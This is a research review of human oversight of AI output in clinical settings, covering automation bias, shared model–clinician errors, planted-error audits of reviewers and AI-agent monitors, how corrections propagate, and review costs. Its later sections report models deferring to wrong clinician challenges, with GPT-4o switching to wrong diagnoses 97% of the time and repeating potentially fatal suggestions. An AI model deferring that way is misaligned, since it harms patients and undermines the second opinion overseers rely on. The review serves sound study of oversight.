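In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled the work of overseeing an AI system, such as deciding whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Some people answered alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short reason. The researchers combined three people's answers by vote to get one answer per question.

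With help, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. These effects nearly offset each other, so overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers per 1,000 questions.

| | People alone | People shown Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
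| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

The model answered 653 of the 1,000 questions correctly without a reviewer, so review is meant for the other 347, shown in the middle row.

In another form of help, closer to a pipeline with intermediate statements, Google's Gemini model split each question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about, and let the person edit its answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of questions, about cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing its text.

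These raters were recruited from Prolific, a website where people do paid online tasks, and were not experts. The comparison is also observational, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. They also sorted questions by whether the model was wrong when it answered alone, but it may have given a particular rater a different answer. The drop in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but we can't assume it applies to physicians without evidence about them.

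### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in NEJM AI in 2026. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that the flawed advice lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

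Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so if the errors did not affect the others, the loss among those who consulted it was roughly 20 to 26 points. Trained physicians seem to be vulnerable to the model's errors even when they are free to ignore it. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, notes that nobody had previously established whether they were.

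Radiologists did worse still in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

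*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when an accurate AI system becomes inaccurate. Forty-eight participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They learned at the start that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

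The participants' accuracy fell with the system's, from 81.5% to 58.3%. In the last block every suggestion was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58.3% of the false suggestions. Random guessing would have caught 50%. The researchers had also added a warning sign in that block by pairing each sound with a picture of a different recording. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

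All three experiments tested advice or final answers. Intermediate statements are easier to review in one respect, because a reviewer can check "kidney function is 52" against the laboratory report, while a radiologist who doubts a rating has nothing to look up. But the reviewer may have to read dozens of statements, nearly all of them true, which makes it harder to stay alert.

### Experts who check drafts and single judgments

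In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they were expected to correct, and four of the replies contained errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). For each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

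An experiment outside medicine comes closest to the review of separate statements. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten points, such as factual accuracy and choice of examples, and gives a reason for each score. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos themselves, then saw the system's scores and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores to be wrong by at least two points. They told participants to verify the assistant's work but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

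The teachers caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and raised false alarms on about 10% of the sound scores. They caught large errors more often than small ones. The researchers had removed planted errors that a teacher could not have verified from the video, so the detection rate for errors of all kinds is probably lower. Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable disagreements, because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste.

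If the teachers' rates applied to the clinic's 1,000 statements, its physicians would catch 13 of the 30 errors and wrongly object to 97 sound statements, or about seven false alarms for each error caught. Most objections in the experiment were right, but roughly a quarter of the scores compared there were planted errors. The same reviewer's objections can be right much less often at work, because real errors are rarer. Kidney results should produce far fewer false alarms than judgments about teaching, since the physician can check the record.

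In a third test, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people, most of them programmers of intermediate skill, to build small software features with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool. The rate was 16.7% among beginners and 57.1% among advanced programmers, but it did not depend on experience with AI agents.

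Reviewers do better in some studies. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may find so many of these errors because misheard words often make no sense in context. A language model's errors tend to read well, so they may be harder to notice. For *MEDEC* (2024), doctors searched clinical notes for errors that researchers had inserted, and they did better than the models of that time. Searching for errors was their only task, though, whereas a physician in a busy clinic has other work to do.

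The clinic example at the start of the report assumed that physicians catch half of the false statements. Studies that planted errors in drafts, scores and code suggest a rate closer to 25–45%. At 30%, review would correct about 14 judgments in that example instead of 24, only a few more than the 10 it spoils.

### Missing facts and misplaced confidence

A reviewer also has to notice what the text leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three published audits of AI-drafted clinical notes. *For the record* suggests that people miss omissions more often than false sentences, but Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors. That study planted only four errors, so it could easily have missed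 a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that the gap between catching false sentences and catching omissions is much smaller for people than for automated checkers.

Reviewers are poor judges of how well they have reviewed. When the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They also spent less time on those tasks, an average of 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, though part of that difference is the time it takes to fix something. A clinic that wants an early warning of careless review would still do better to measure how long physicians spend on each statement than to ask how confident they are. The four seconds per answer in Color Health's trial would be a reason to investigate, however confident the physician was.

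### Errors that the model and the physician share

Even careful reviewers would miss some errors. Suppose the model gives the old kidney limit of 30, which the physician also learned in medical school. She reads the rule attentively, agrees with it and approves it. This is a *shared error*, in which both the model and the reviewer are wrong.

Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital measure shared errors before it adopts a model. Clinicians first diagnose a set of cases without seeing the model's output. The model then works on the same information, and evaluators compare both with an agreed correct answer. The audit's worked example uses invented figures for 1,000 cases:

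| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases (9.5%) and the model in 75 (7.5%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%). In the example, both are wrong in 15 cases (1.5%), 2.1 times as many. The hospital needs the clinician for the cases that the model gets wrong, and she errs in 20% of those, compared with 9.5% of all cases.

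The table also gives a rough upper limit on how many errors review can catch. The clinician is right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, so she would catch 80% of the model's errors if she always kept to her own judgment. To find out how many she does catch, the hospital has to repeat the test while showing her the model's output, as Amoei and colleagues also recommend.

Shi and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation with real data, although not with clinicians. When people worked alone, they and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0%, so there were 1.7 times as many shared errors as expected. Among people who had seen Sonnet's candidates, shared errors rose to about 27.6%, or 2.1 times the expected number. Some questions are hard for both people and models, which explains some of the overlap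 even before anyone sees advice. The rest looks like deference, although the comparison was not randomised.

Two reviewers who have never met can also make the same errors. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which different programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A model trained largely on clinicians' writing may likewise have learned their mistakes.

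The audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, that a hospital refuse a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent, and treat the audit as too small if the margin of error spans that threshold. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit on its own cases. The clinic, with its 1,000 patients a year, has too few cases to prove independence. It could still benefit from reading the 15 shared errors one by one, because if six of them involved the same outdated limit, it would know what to fix.

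If the physician already believes a false statement in the text, reading more carefully won't help her notice it. She needs a source other than her memory, such as the current guideline or a colleague who trained somewhere else.

### Judging before seeing the model's text

If people defer to what they have read, the obvious remedy is to have them decide first, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. Some evidence supports it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw an AI system's suggestion before forming their own view became noticeably more likely to defer to it, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation.

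In the heart-sound experiment, having participants judge each recording before seeing the AI system's suggestion did not help. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to classify each recording alone, then see the suggestion and revise their answer if they wished. The other half saw the suggestion first. In the last block, where every suggestion was wrong, participants who judged first got 52.1% of their final answers right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the suggestion first.

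After listening, participants' initial judgments were right as often as earlier in the experiment, but they then abandoned some of the correct ones. The researchers suspect that the system's advertised accuracy of 96% made participants doubt themselves instead of the system, since their confidence in their own judgment dropped faster than their trust in the system. This explanation is tentative, and a physician with a patient's full history might be less likely to abandon a correct judgment.

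Other trials had intermediate results. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a model's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it afterward scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the order matters less than many people assume, though the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. Both groups did better than physicians who used conventional resources (75%).

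Everett and colleagues also noticed the model deferring to clinicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the model had. The model could read the clinician's answer and was apparently influenced by it. A pipeline that asks the physician for her view first should therefore hide that view from the model, so that it doesn't simply copy her answer.

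Judging first may still be worth doing if the clinic changes how it handles disagreements. In the heart-sound experiment, the harm came from people revising their own correct answers. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge first or in parallel, and that the hospital send disagreements to an independent second clinician. This rule would prevent the first physician from abandoning a correct answer on her own, but none of these experiments tested it.

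Among physicians who followed the instructions in Everett's trial, those who judged first also needed about a minute and a half longer per case. The clinic could keep the extra work small by asking the physician only to type in the latest kidney result before the screen shows the model's. If she enters 24 and the model has written 52, a program can detect the mismatch even if she doesn't notice it.

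### Showing the source

A citation lets the reviewer check a statement but also makes it more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and attaches sources to its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer to each question, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

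Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, partly because of the sources. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most physicians found at least one supporting source and on 65.8% of the others, so physicians were usually right to treat a supporting source as a sign that CORA's answer was correct.

In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. Committing to an answer before seeing CORA's, as all of these physicians had, did not prevent them from abandoning correct answers.

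The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it. But the pattern fits the clinic's problem well, because last year's laboratory report does support the outdated figure of 52.

It may be safer to show the evidence and hold back the conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. The clinic could similarly ask the physician which of the two kidney results applies and show "may start" only after she has chosen.

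### Planting errors on purpose

These findings don't measure how well a particular clinic's physicians review. A clinic can test that by planting errors among the real statements, as the researchers did. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for the people who oversee AI agents, which counts how many deliberately planted flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It compares this with medical testing, where laboratories process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

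If physicians catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the clinic's true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. That is precise enough to tell good review from bad, but not to detect a small decline. The software has to restore the true value as soon as the physician responds, whether or not she caught the error, because a planted 52 could otherwise put a patient on the wrong drug.

Planted errors test only whether reviewers notice the kinds of error that were planted. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point about errors planted in scientific analyses, such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test. Similarly, a clinic that plants only miscopied numbers does not learn whether its physicians notice a missing exception. It should therefore plant each of the five kinds of factual defect, as well as omissions, and report how often physicians catch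 each kind.

Omissions are hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, or the note no longer read naturally. For example, if a clinic deletes one sentence about a patient's second drug, the drug may still be in the medication list, and a physician who reports no omission has then made no mistake.

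Planting errors might also make reviewers better, if they are told how they did. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round. They then saw their results, and in the next round they fixed 51.4%. The researchers had varied which tasks came first, so easier tasks don't explain the gain, but practice might.

Reviewers' alertness can fade quickly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, an annual test would do little to keep reviewers vigilant for the rest of the year. The clinic would need to mix planted errors into ordinary work and promptly tell physicians which ones they had missed.

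## What happens after a statement is corrected

If a physician notices that the pipeline used last year's kidney result, the prescription based on it can still go through unless she enters the right value and the change reaches every statement that relies on the old one. Either step can fail, so review may prevent fewer mistakes than reviewers catch.

### Following one correction through the notes

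Suppose the pipeline has written these notes and concluded that the patient may start the drug:

1. The patient's kidney function is 52.
2. The minimum for the drug is 45.
3. Kidney function is no obstacle to the drug.
4. The patient can take the standard dose.
5. The patient takes no other drugs.

The physician changes the kidney function value from 52 to 24. Statement 3 is now false, and statement 4 is unsupported because it depends on statement 3. Statements 2 and 5 still hold. If she edits only the number, the last stage receives notes containing both a kidney function of 24 and the claim that kidney function is no obstacle to the drug. Code that compares the number with the limit will rule out the drug, but a language model may base its answer on either statement.

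Models often act on a conclusion after its basis has failed. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) simulated long chats with an assistant that publishes software. The assistant checked an item and stored the result "passed". Much later, the user mentioned that a signing key was no longer valid, without saying that the item depended on it. When the user then asked for publication, the assistant published 62% of the items that had failed in this indirect way. The notes it retrieved often didn't mention the failed component. When they did and the assistant decided without a new check, it still published 199 of 318 failing items.

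The remedy is to store each conclusion with links to the statements it rests on. A program can then follow these links from the corrected statement to everything that depends on it. Truth maintenance systems have worked this way since the 1970s. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) points out that the search is fast and needs no language model. In the software experiment, links reduced the share of failing items published from 62% to 0.3%.

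A statement that loses its support may still be true. If the physician had changed 52 to 50, for example, statement 3 would still be true. The software assistant's memory therefore marked affected results as unsettled, so the assistant checked them again. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use a similar label, "needs verification", and keep the replaced text as history. That history would be useful in the clinic, because a fall from 52 to 24 within a year is itself a warning sign. When Wang, Liu and colleagues switched off the step that follows the links, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 in 300 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

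*PhysScope* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test and found a clearer effect. A model solved physics problems from text and diagrams while a program listed the model's premises, their sources and the equations that used them. Whenever the model replaced a premise, the program withdrew everything that depended on it. Without that step, the model's score on 512 problems fell from 41.2% to 35.7%, although it read the diagrams just as accurately.

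Links help only if they are complete. In a version of the software experiment where users mentioned some dependencies in a separate conversation, the model failed to record many of them. The assistant published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The clinic's model could likewise fail to record that the standard dose depends on kidney function. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system in which a model looks for unrecorded dependencies and then verifies each one, but the system may miss some.

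### Rerunning or deleting instead

Rerunning everything after the edit avoids the need for links. In the software experiment, discarding every earlier result after any failure was as safe as following links, but it required 32% more checks. For a short list of notes, rerunning everything would take little extra computing.

The greater problem is that a rerun can change text the physician has already approved. *MemShift* (2026) notes that software build tools benefit from this approach because their rebuilds are deterministic: the same inputs always give the same result. But a language model may word statement 5 differently the second time, or get it wrong. The pipeline should therefore keep approved statements that don't depend on the edit and show the physician whatever else has changed.

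A rerun can also bring back the original error. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, observed that a model may admit a mistake pointed out in conversation and then repeat it. In their system, a person edits the model's reasoning directly. The software highlights the edit, removes nearly all the text after it and masks numbers in the rest, so that the model is less likely to reproduce its old answer. On 20,000 hard science and mathematics problems, a model solved 54.2% unaided, 65.2% after one correction in conversation, and 74.9% after one direct edit.

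Even the direct edit repaired fewer than half of the wrong answers on the first attempt. In most of these tests, a program with the reference solutions made the corrections, so a lack of good information did not cause the low repair rate. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models given near-perfect feedback stopped improving before they reached the accuracy they should have.

A physician can reasonably delete a statement without replacing it when she knows that it is wrong but doesn't know what is true. However, she has to make the gap visible, because if she only deletes the 52 and the last stage can read the patient's record, the model may find the 52 again. An entry such as "kidney function unknown, new test needed" indicates that the last stage should withhold approval.

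An expert who leaves the rewriting to the model should at least say what is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 89% of the problems in its replies to real users when given their feedback, compared with 70% without it. A small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

### Corrections that introduce errors

Some corrections replace a true statement with a false one. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often this happened in an automated system that answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines:

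1. GPT-5.4 wrote an answer of six or seven sentences from memory.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims that each stated one fact.
3. For each general medical claim, a search program retrieved five passages from the guidelines.
4. The cheaper model judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it open.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the system split and checked the new answer again, up to three times.

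The researchers ran every question three times with each of four search methods, which gave 1,920 final answers. They then examined every claim that the checker had refuted in the first round, and a physician confirmed the genuine errors. Of the 606 refuted claims, 284 (47%) were genuine errors. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, so the checker was wrong to refute them.

The system improved the answers overall, and only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error that the checker had flagged. Those answers contained 49 such errors, and the correction process had introduced 17 of them (35%). The 35% excludes errors that the checker accepted. In a blind review of 100 accepted claims, the physician found five that were wrong, so the percentage may not hold for all the errors that reached readers.

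Most of the new errors arose when the checker refuted a correct claim. The same claim often appeared in several runs, so the researchers also counted each distinct claim once. Of 59 distinct claims that were wrong, the system corrected 38 cleanly and replaced 4 with new errors. Of 75 distinct claims that were right but that the checker had refuted, it turned 15 into errors. A wrong objection was about three times as likely to produce a new error as a justified one, because the rewriting model could address it only by changing or weakening a true sentence.

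The same thing can happen in the clinic if a physician marks a sound statement as wrong and leaves the model to rewrite it. If she writes the replacement herself, the model doesn't have to infer the correction, and the result depends on whether she is right. How often physicians are right varies greatly with the kind of statement. Color Health's physician, who mostly corrected facts and dates, seldom made a wrong change, whereas the physicians who edited AMIE's lists of diagnoses made more of them worse than better.

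### How readily models defer to a clinician

Code follows every edit, even a wrong one, but a language model might not. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran each case 20 times per condition on eight models in 21 configurations.

Each model first diagnosed the case alone. In a second condition, it also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps. In a third, the researchers removed the right diagnosis and replaced the sensible next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The researchers always instructed the model to do its own analysis.

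On average, expert input raised the share of runs in which the model listed the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and flawed input lowered it by 5.4 points. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because a model could copy the right diagnosis from the expert's list, whereas the flawed list merely left it out. The drop from flawed input ranged from none for one version of Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Clinicians had judged some of the suggested next steps potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once.

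Another experiment came closer to correction. After the model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for the right one if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. The table shows how often three of the configurations changed their diagnosis. The last two columns apply those rates to 40 hypothetical challenges and give the number of wrong diagnoses corrected minus the number of right diagnoses made wrong.

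| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | Net repairs: 30 right challenges, 10 wrong | Net repairs: 10 right challenges, 30 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | +20 | −19 |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | +21 | −5 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | +7 | +1 |

If a reviewer makes *R* right challenges and *W* wrong ones, and the model follows a share *c* of the right ones and *s* of the wrong ones, the net number of repairs is *cR* − *sW*. A model that follows most challenges will also adopt many of the reviewer's errors, while one that follows few will miss most of her corrections. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o makes more net repairs than GPT-5 with extended reasoning once right challenges outnumber wrong ones by about five to four.

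These models are no longer the newest, and the clinicians argued about diagnoses rather than single facts. Still, the calculation suggests treating corrections to facts differently from disputes over diagnoses. When a physician corrects a kidney result, she is very likely to be right, so the pipeline should accept her correction. When she disputes a diagnosis, the clinic has less reason to assume that she is right and the model is wrong, and a model that always adopts her view no longer provides a second opinion.

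Attributing a diagnosis to clinicians can influence a model even when no argument is given. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models 1,035 cases, one piece of evidence at a time, and asked for a diagnosis. They then presented a wrong diagnosis, attributed it to either experienced clinicians or neighbours without medical training, and asked the model to reconsider. Every model's final accuracy was lower after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. Med42-70B, a model adapted for medicine, scored 58.3% after the neighbours' advice and 20.1% after the clinicians'.

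The clinicians' message also claimed that they had reviewed the case independently, so their title doesn't explain the whole gap. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini scored 64.9% with advice attributed to clinicians and 71.8% with advice attributed to neighbours, a gap about half the original size. Most of the seven models were small, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning. But the advice contained no new findings about the patient, so a careful reader would have had little reason to abandon a correct diagnosis.

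### Safeguards for edits

The simplest safeguard is to require a source for each edit. The physician could select last week's laboratory report, and the software would copy the 24 and its date into the notes. This would prevent typing mistakes and let a colleague verify the change. The physics system has a similar requirement: the model must look at the text or diagram again before it can replace a value it read there. Without that requirement, the share of content it identified correctly fell from 93.8% to 86.1%, and its score on the problems fell from 41.2% to 38.4%. The model was revising its own readings in that test, so the benefit for human edits is unknown.

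The physician should also record her reason, mainly to help people who later investigate a mistake. Masimov and colleagues could trace errors to the correction process only because their system had stored a verdict, a passage and a reason for every claim.

It is less clear whether the model should see her reason. In the experiment with arguing clinicians, GPT-5 without extended reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis 16.5% of the time when it was only asserted and 45.7% of the time when it came with a reason. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding a reason lowered the rate from 73.9% to 42.9%. The clinic would have to try corrections with and without her reason in its own intervention tests.

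Physicians should be able to say when they are unsure. When Lopez and colleagues added a sentence in which the clinician admitted being unsure, flawed input no longer lowered GPT-5's accuracy, and expert input helped as much as before. But the added sentence didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

The best evidence for a second reader comes from the cardiology study, in which a stronger model rechecked the refuted claims. In 20 of the 44 cases where correction did harm, the stronger model would not have objected to the claim. It also failed to confirm 50 of the 284 genuine errors. Requiring both checkers to agree before correcting a claim would have prevented nearly half of that harm but blocked about one in six justified corrections. Both checkers were language models, and none of these studies tested a second physician.

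The clinic could limit the loss by asking for a second reader only when an edit reverses the judgment, and by making only some of those edits wait for the check. An edit that turns "may start" into a refusal can take effect at once, while a colleague checks it. An edit that turns a refusal into an approval should wait, because a mistake would put the patient on a dangerous drug.

If the two physicians disagree, they should settle the matter themselves instead of passing both opinions to the model. When Fang and colleagues described a panel of five clinicians to GPT-5-mini, the model's accuracy rose from 64.3% when one clinician supported the right diagnosis to 90.1% when four did. The evidence about the patient was the same each time, so the model's answers depended partly on how many clinicians supported a diagnosis.

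The physician should also see the notes again after the rerun. In *CAM-Bench* (2026), a collection of mathematics problems, a repair to a faulty entry could address only the defect that the reviewer had reported, and the same reviewer then checked that the repair had not created another. A second look at the notes would show the physician whether the rerun had removed "no obstacle" and the standard dose as well as the 52.

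## What review costs and how to choose what to check

If a physician reviews every statement, the clinic pays her to spend most of her time on true ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong judgment costs, as an example with invented figures can show.

Suppose each judgment depends on ten statements, each with a 3% chance of being false, and a single false statement makes the judgment wrong. Without review, 26.3% of judgments are wrong. If the physician catches 70% of the false statements and always corrects them, each statement has a 0.9% chance of remaining false, and the share of wrong judgments falls to 1 − 0.991^10, or 8.6%. If she catches only 20%, the share falls only to 21.6%.

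At two minutes per statement and $120 an hour, reviewing a case costs $40. The break-even point is this cost divided by the reduction in the chance of a wrong judgment. Review therefore pays when a wrong judgment costs more than about $227 at the 70% catch rate ($40 ÷ 0.176), or about $853 at the 20% catch rate ($40 ÷ 0.047). At the 25–45% catch rates in most of the studies with planted errors, the break-even point would be between roughly $370 and $680.

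Whether full review is worth the cost depends much more on the error rate than on the length of the list, because a longer list takes more time to review but also contains more errors. Checking one statement costs $4 and, at a 70% catch rate, finds an error 2.1% of the time, so each error found costs about $190. If a better model makes half as many errors, each one costs about $381 to find. Full review therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless the physician can check faster or choose what to check.

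### False alarms, delay and reuse

The figures so far are for a physician who never wrongly changes a true statement. In Color Health's trial, the physician wrongly changed 0.1% of the answers. The table shows the results at that rate and at 1%, with everything else as before.

| Catch rate | Sound statements spoiled | Judgments still wrong | Review pays if a wrong judgment costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
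| 70% | none | 8.6% | $227 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 9.5% | $239 |
| 70% | 1% | 17.2% | $442 |
| 20% | none | 21.6% | $853 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 22.3% | $1,022 |
| 20% | 1% | 29.0% | never pays |

In the last row, the physician corrects 0.6% of all statements and introduces errors into almost 1%, so the clinic would do better without her review even if it were free.

If waiting for the physician costs the equivalent of $20 per case, the two original break-even points rise to $341 and $1,279. The cost of delay also depends on how many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy for a system that can either accept a model's answer or send the question to an expert's queue. The system should send the question only if the expected cost of accepting the answer exceeds the cost of one more review, including the extra delay for later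 cases. If the expert finishes one case per hour, the waiting times for ten queued cases add up to 55 hours, and those for twenty add up to 210. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference while experts kept up, but it mattered a great deal once cases piled up. A clinic that always sends the same share of cases to review will therefore send too many when it is busy.

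Reusing approved rules lowers the cost of review. If three of the ten statements are rules that apply to all 1,000 patients, the physician can check them once for $12, or about a cent per patient. The other seven statements are specific to each case and cost $28 per patient, which lowers the break-even points to $159 and $597.

### How long review takes in practice

The most widely cited estimate of review time comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and assessing a model's work took 109 minutes. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed about 4.5 minutes per task, which makes it 90 times as fast as a person if nobody checks the result.

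They then assumed that a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

generation + review + (1 − *w*) × time to do the task by hand,

where *w* is the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work to a professional's. For GPT-5, *w* was 39%, so the total was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The 90-fold gain shrank to a factor of 1.12. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, professionals would have finished sooner without the model.

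Newer models win more often, but review time limits how much they can save. At a win rate of 80%, the same formula gives a factor of 2.1. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the factor could not exceed 3.6 even if every draft were acceptable. Lijo also notes that redoing the whole task is a pessimistic assumption, because some failed drafts need only a small repair. The true factor for GPT-5 therefore lies between 1.12 and 3.6.

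The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that it doesn't capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. The review times are also approximate because they come from graders comparing several pieces of work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a fuller record for the same tasks that includes the time experts spend prompting, correcting and waiting for the model.

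Most studies in single fields have timed the whole job rather than the review alone. Lijo collects several. Another such study is *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, in which Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) tested their own company's product with 13 clinical research coordinators.

| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
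| Consulting task chosen to be too hard for the model | 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7 | 60.0% correct instead of 84.5% | Lijo |
| Physicians' clinical reasoning | About 2 minutes longer per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher | Lijo |
| Experienced open-source programmers | 19% longer | 14.9 minutes of fixes after review instead of 9.7, possibly by chance | Lijo |
| Extracting facts from clinical trial plans | At least 40% shorter | More accurate | Babaeipour and colleagues |

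The consultants saved time partly by making more mistakes. Lijo compares the two by dividing the minutes saved by the increase in errors. The consultants saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave a wrong answer 24.5 percentage points more often, so the model was worth using only if someone could later undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. A clinic evaluating its own review process should record both the time it takes and the errors that get through.
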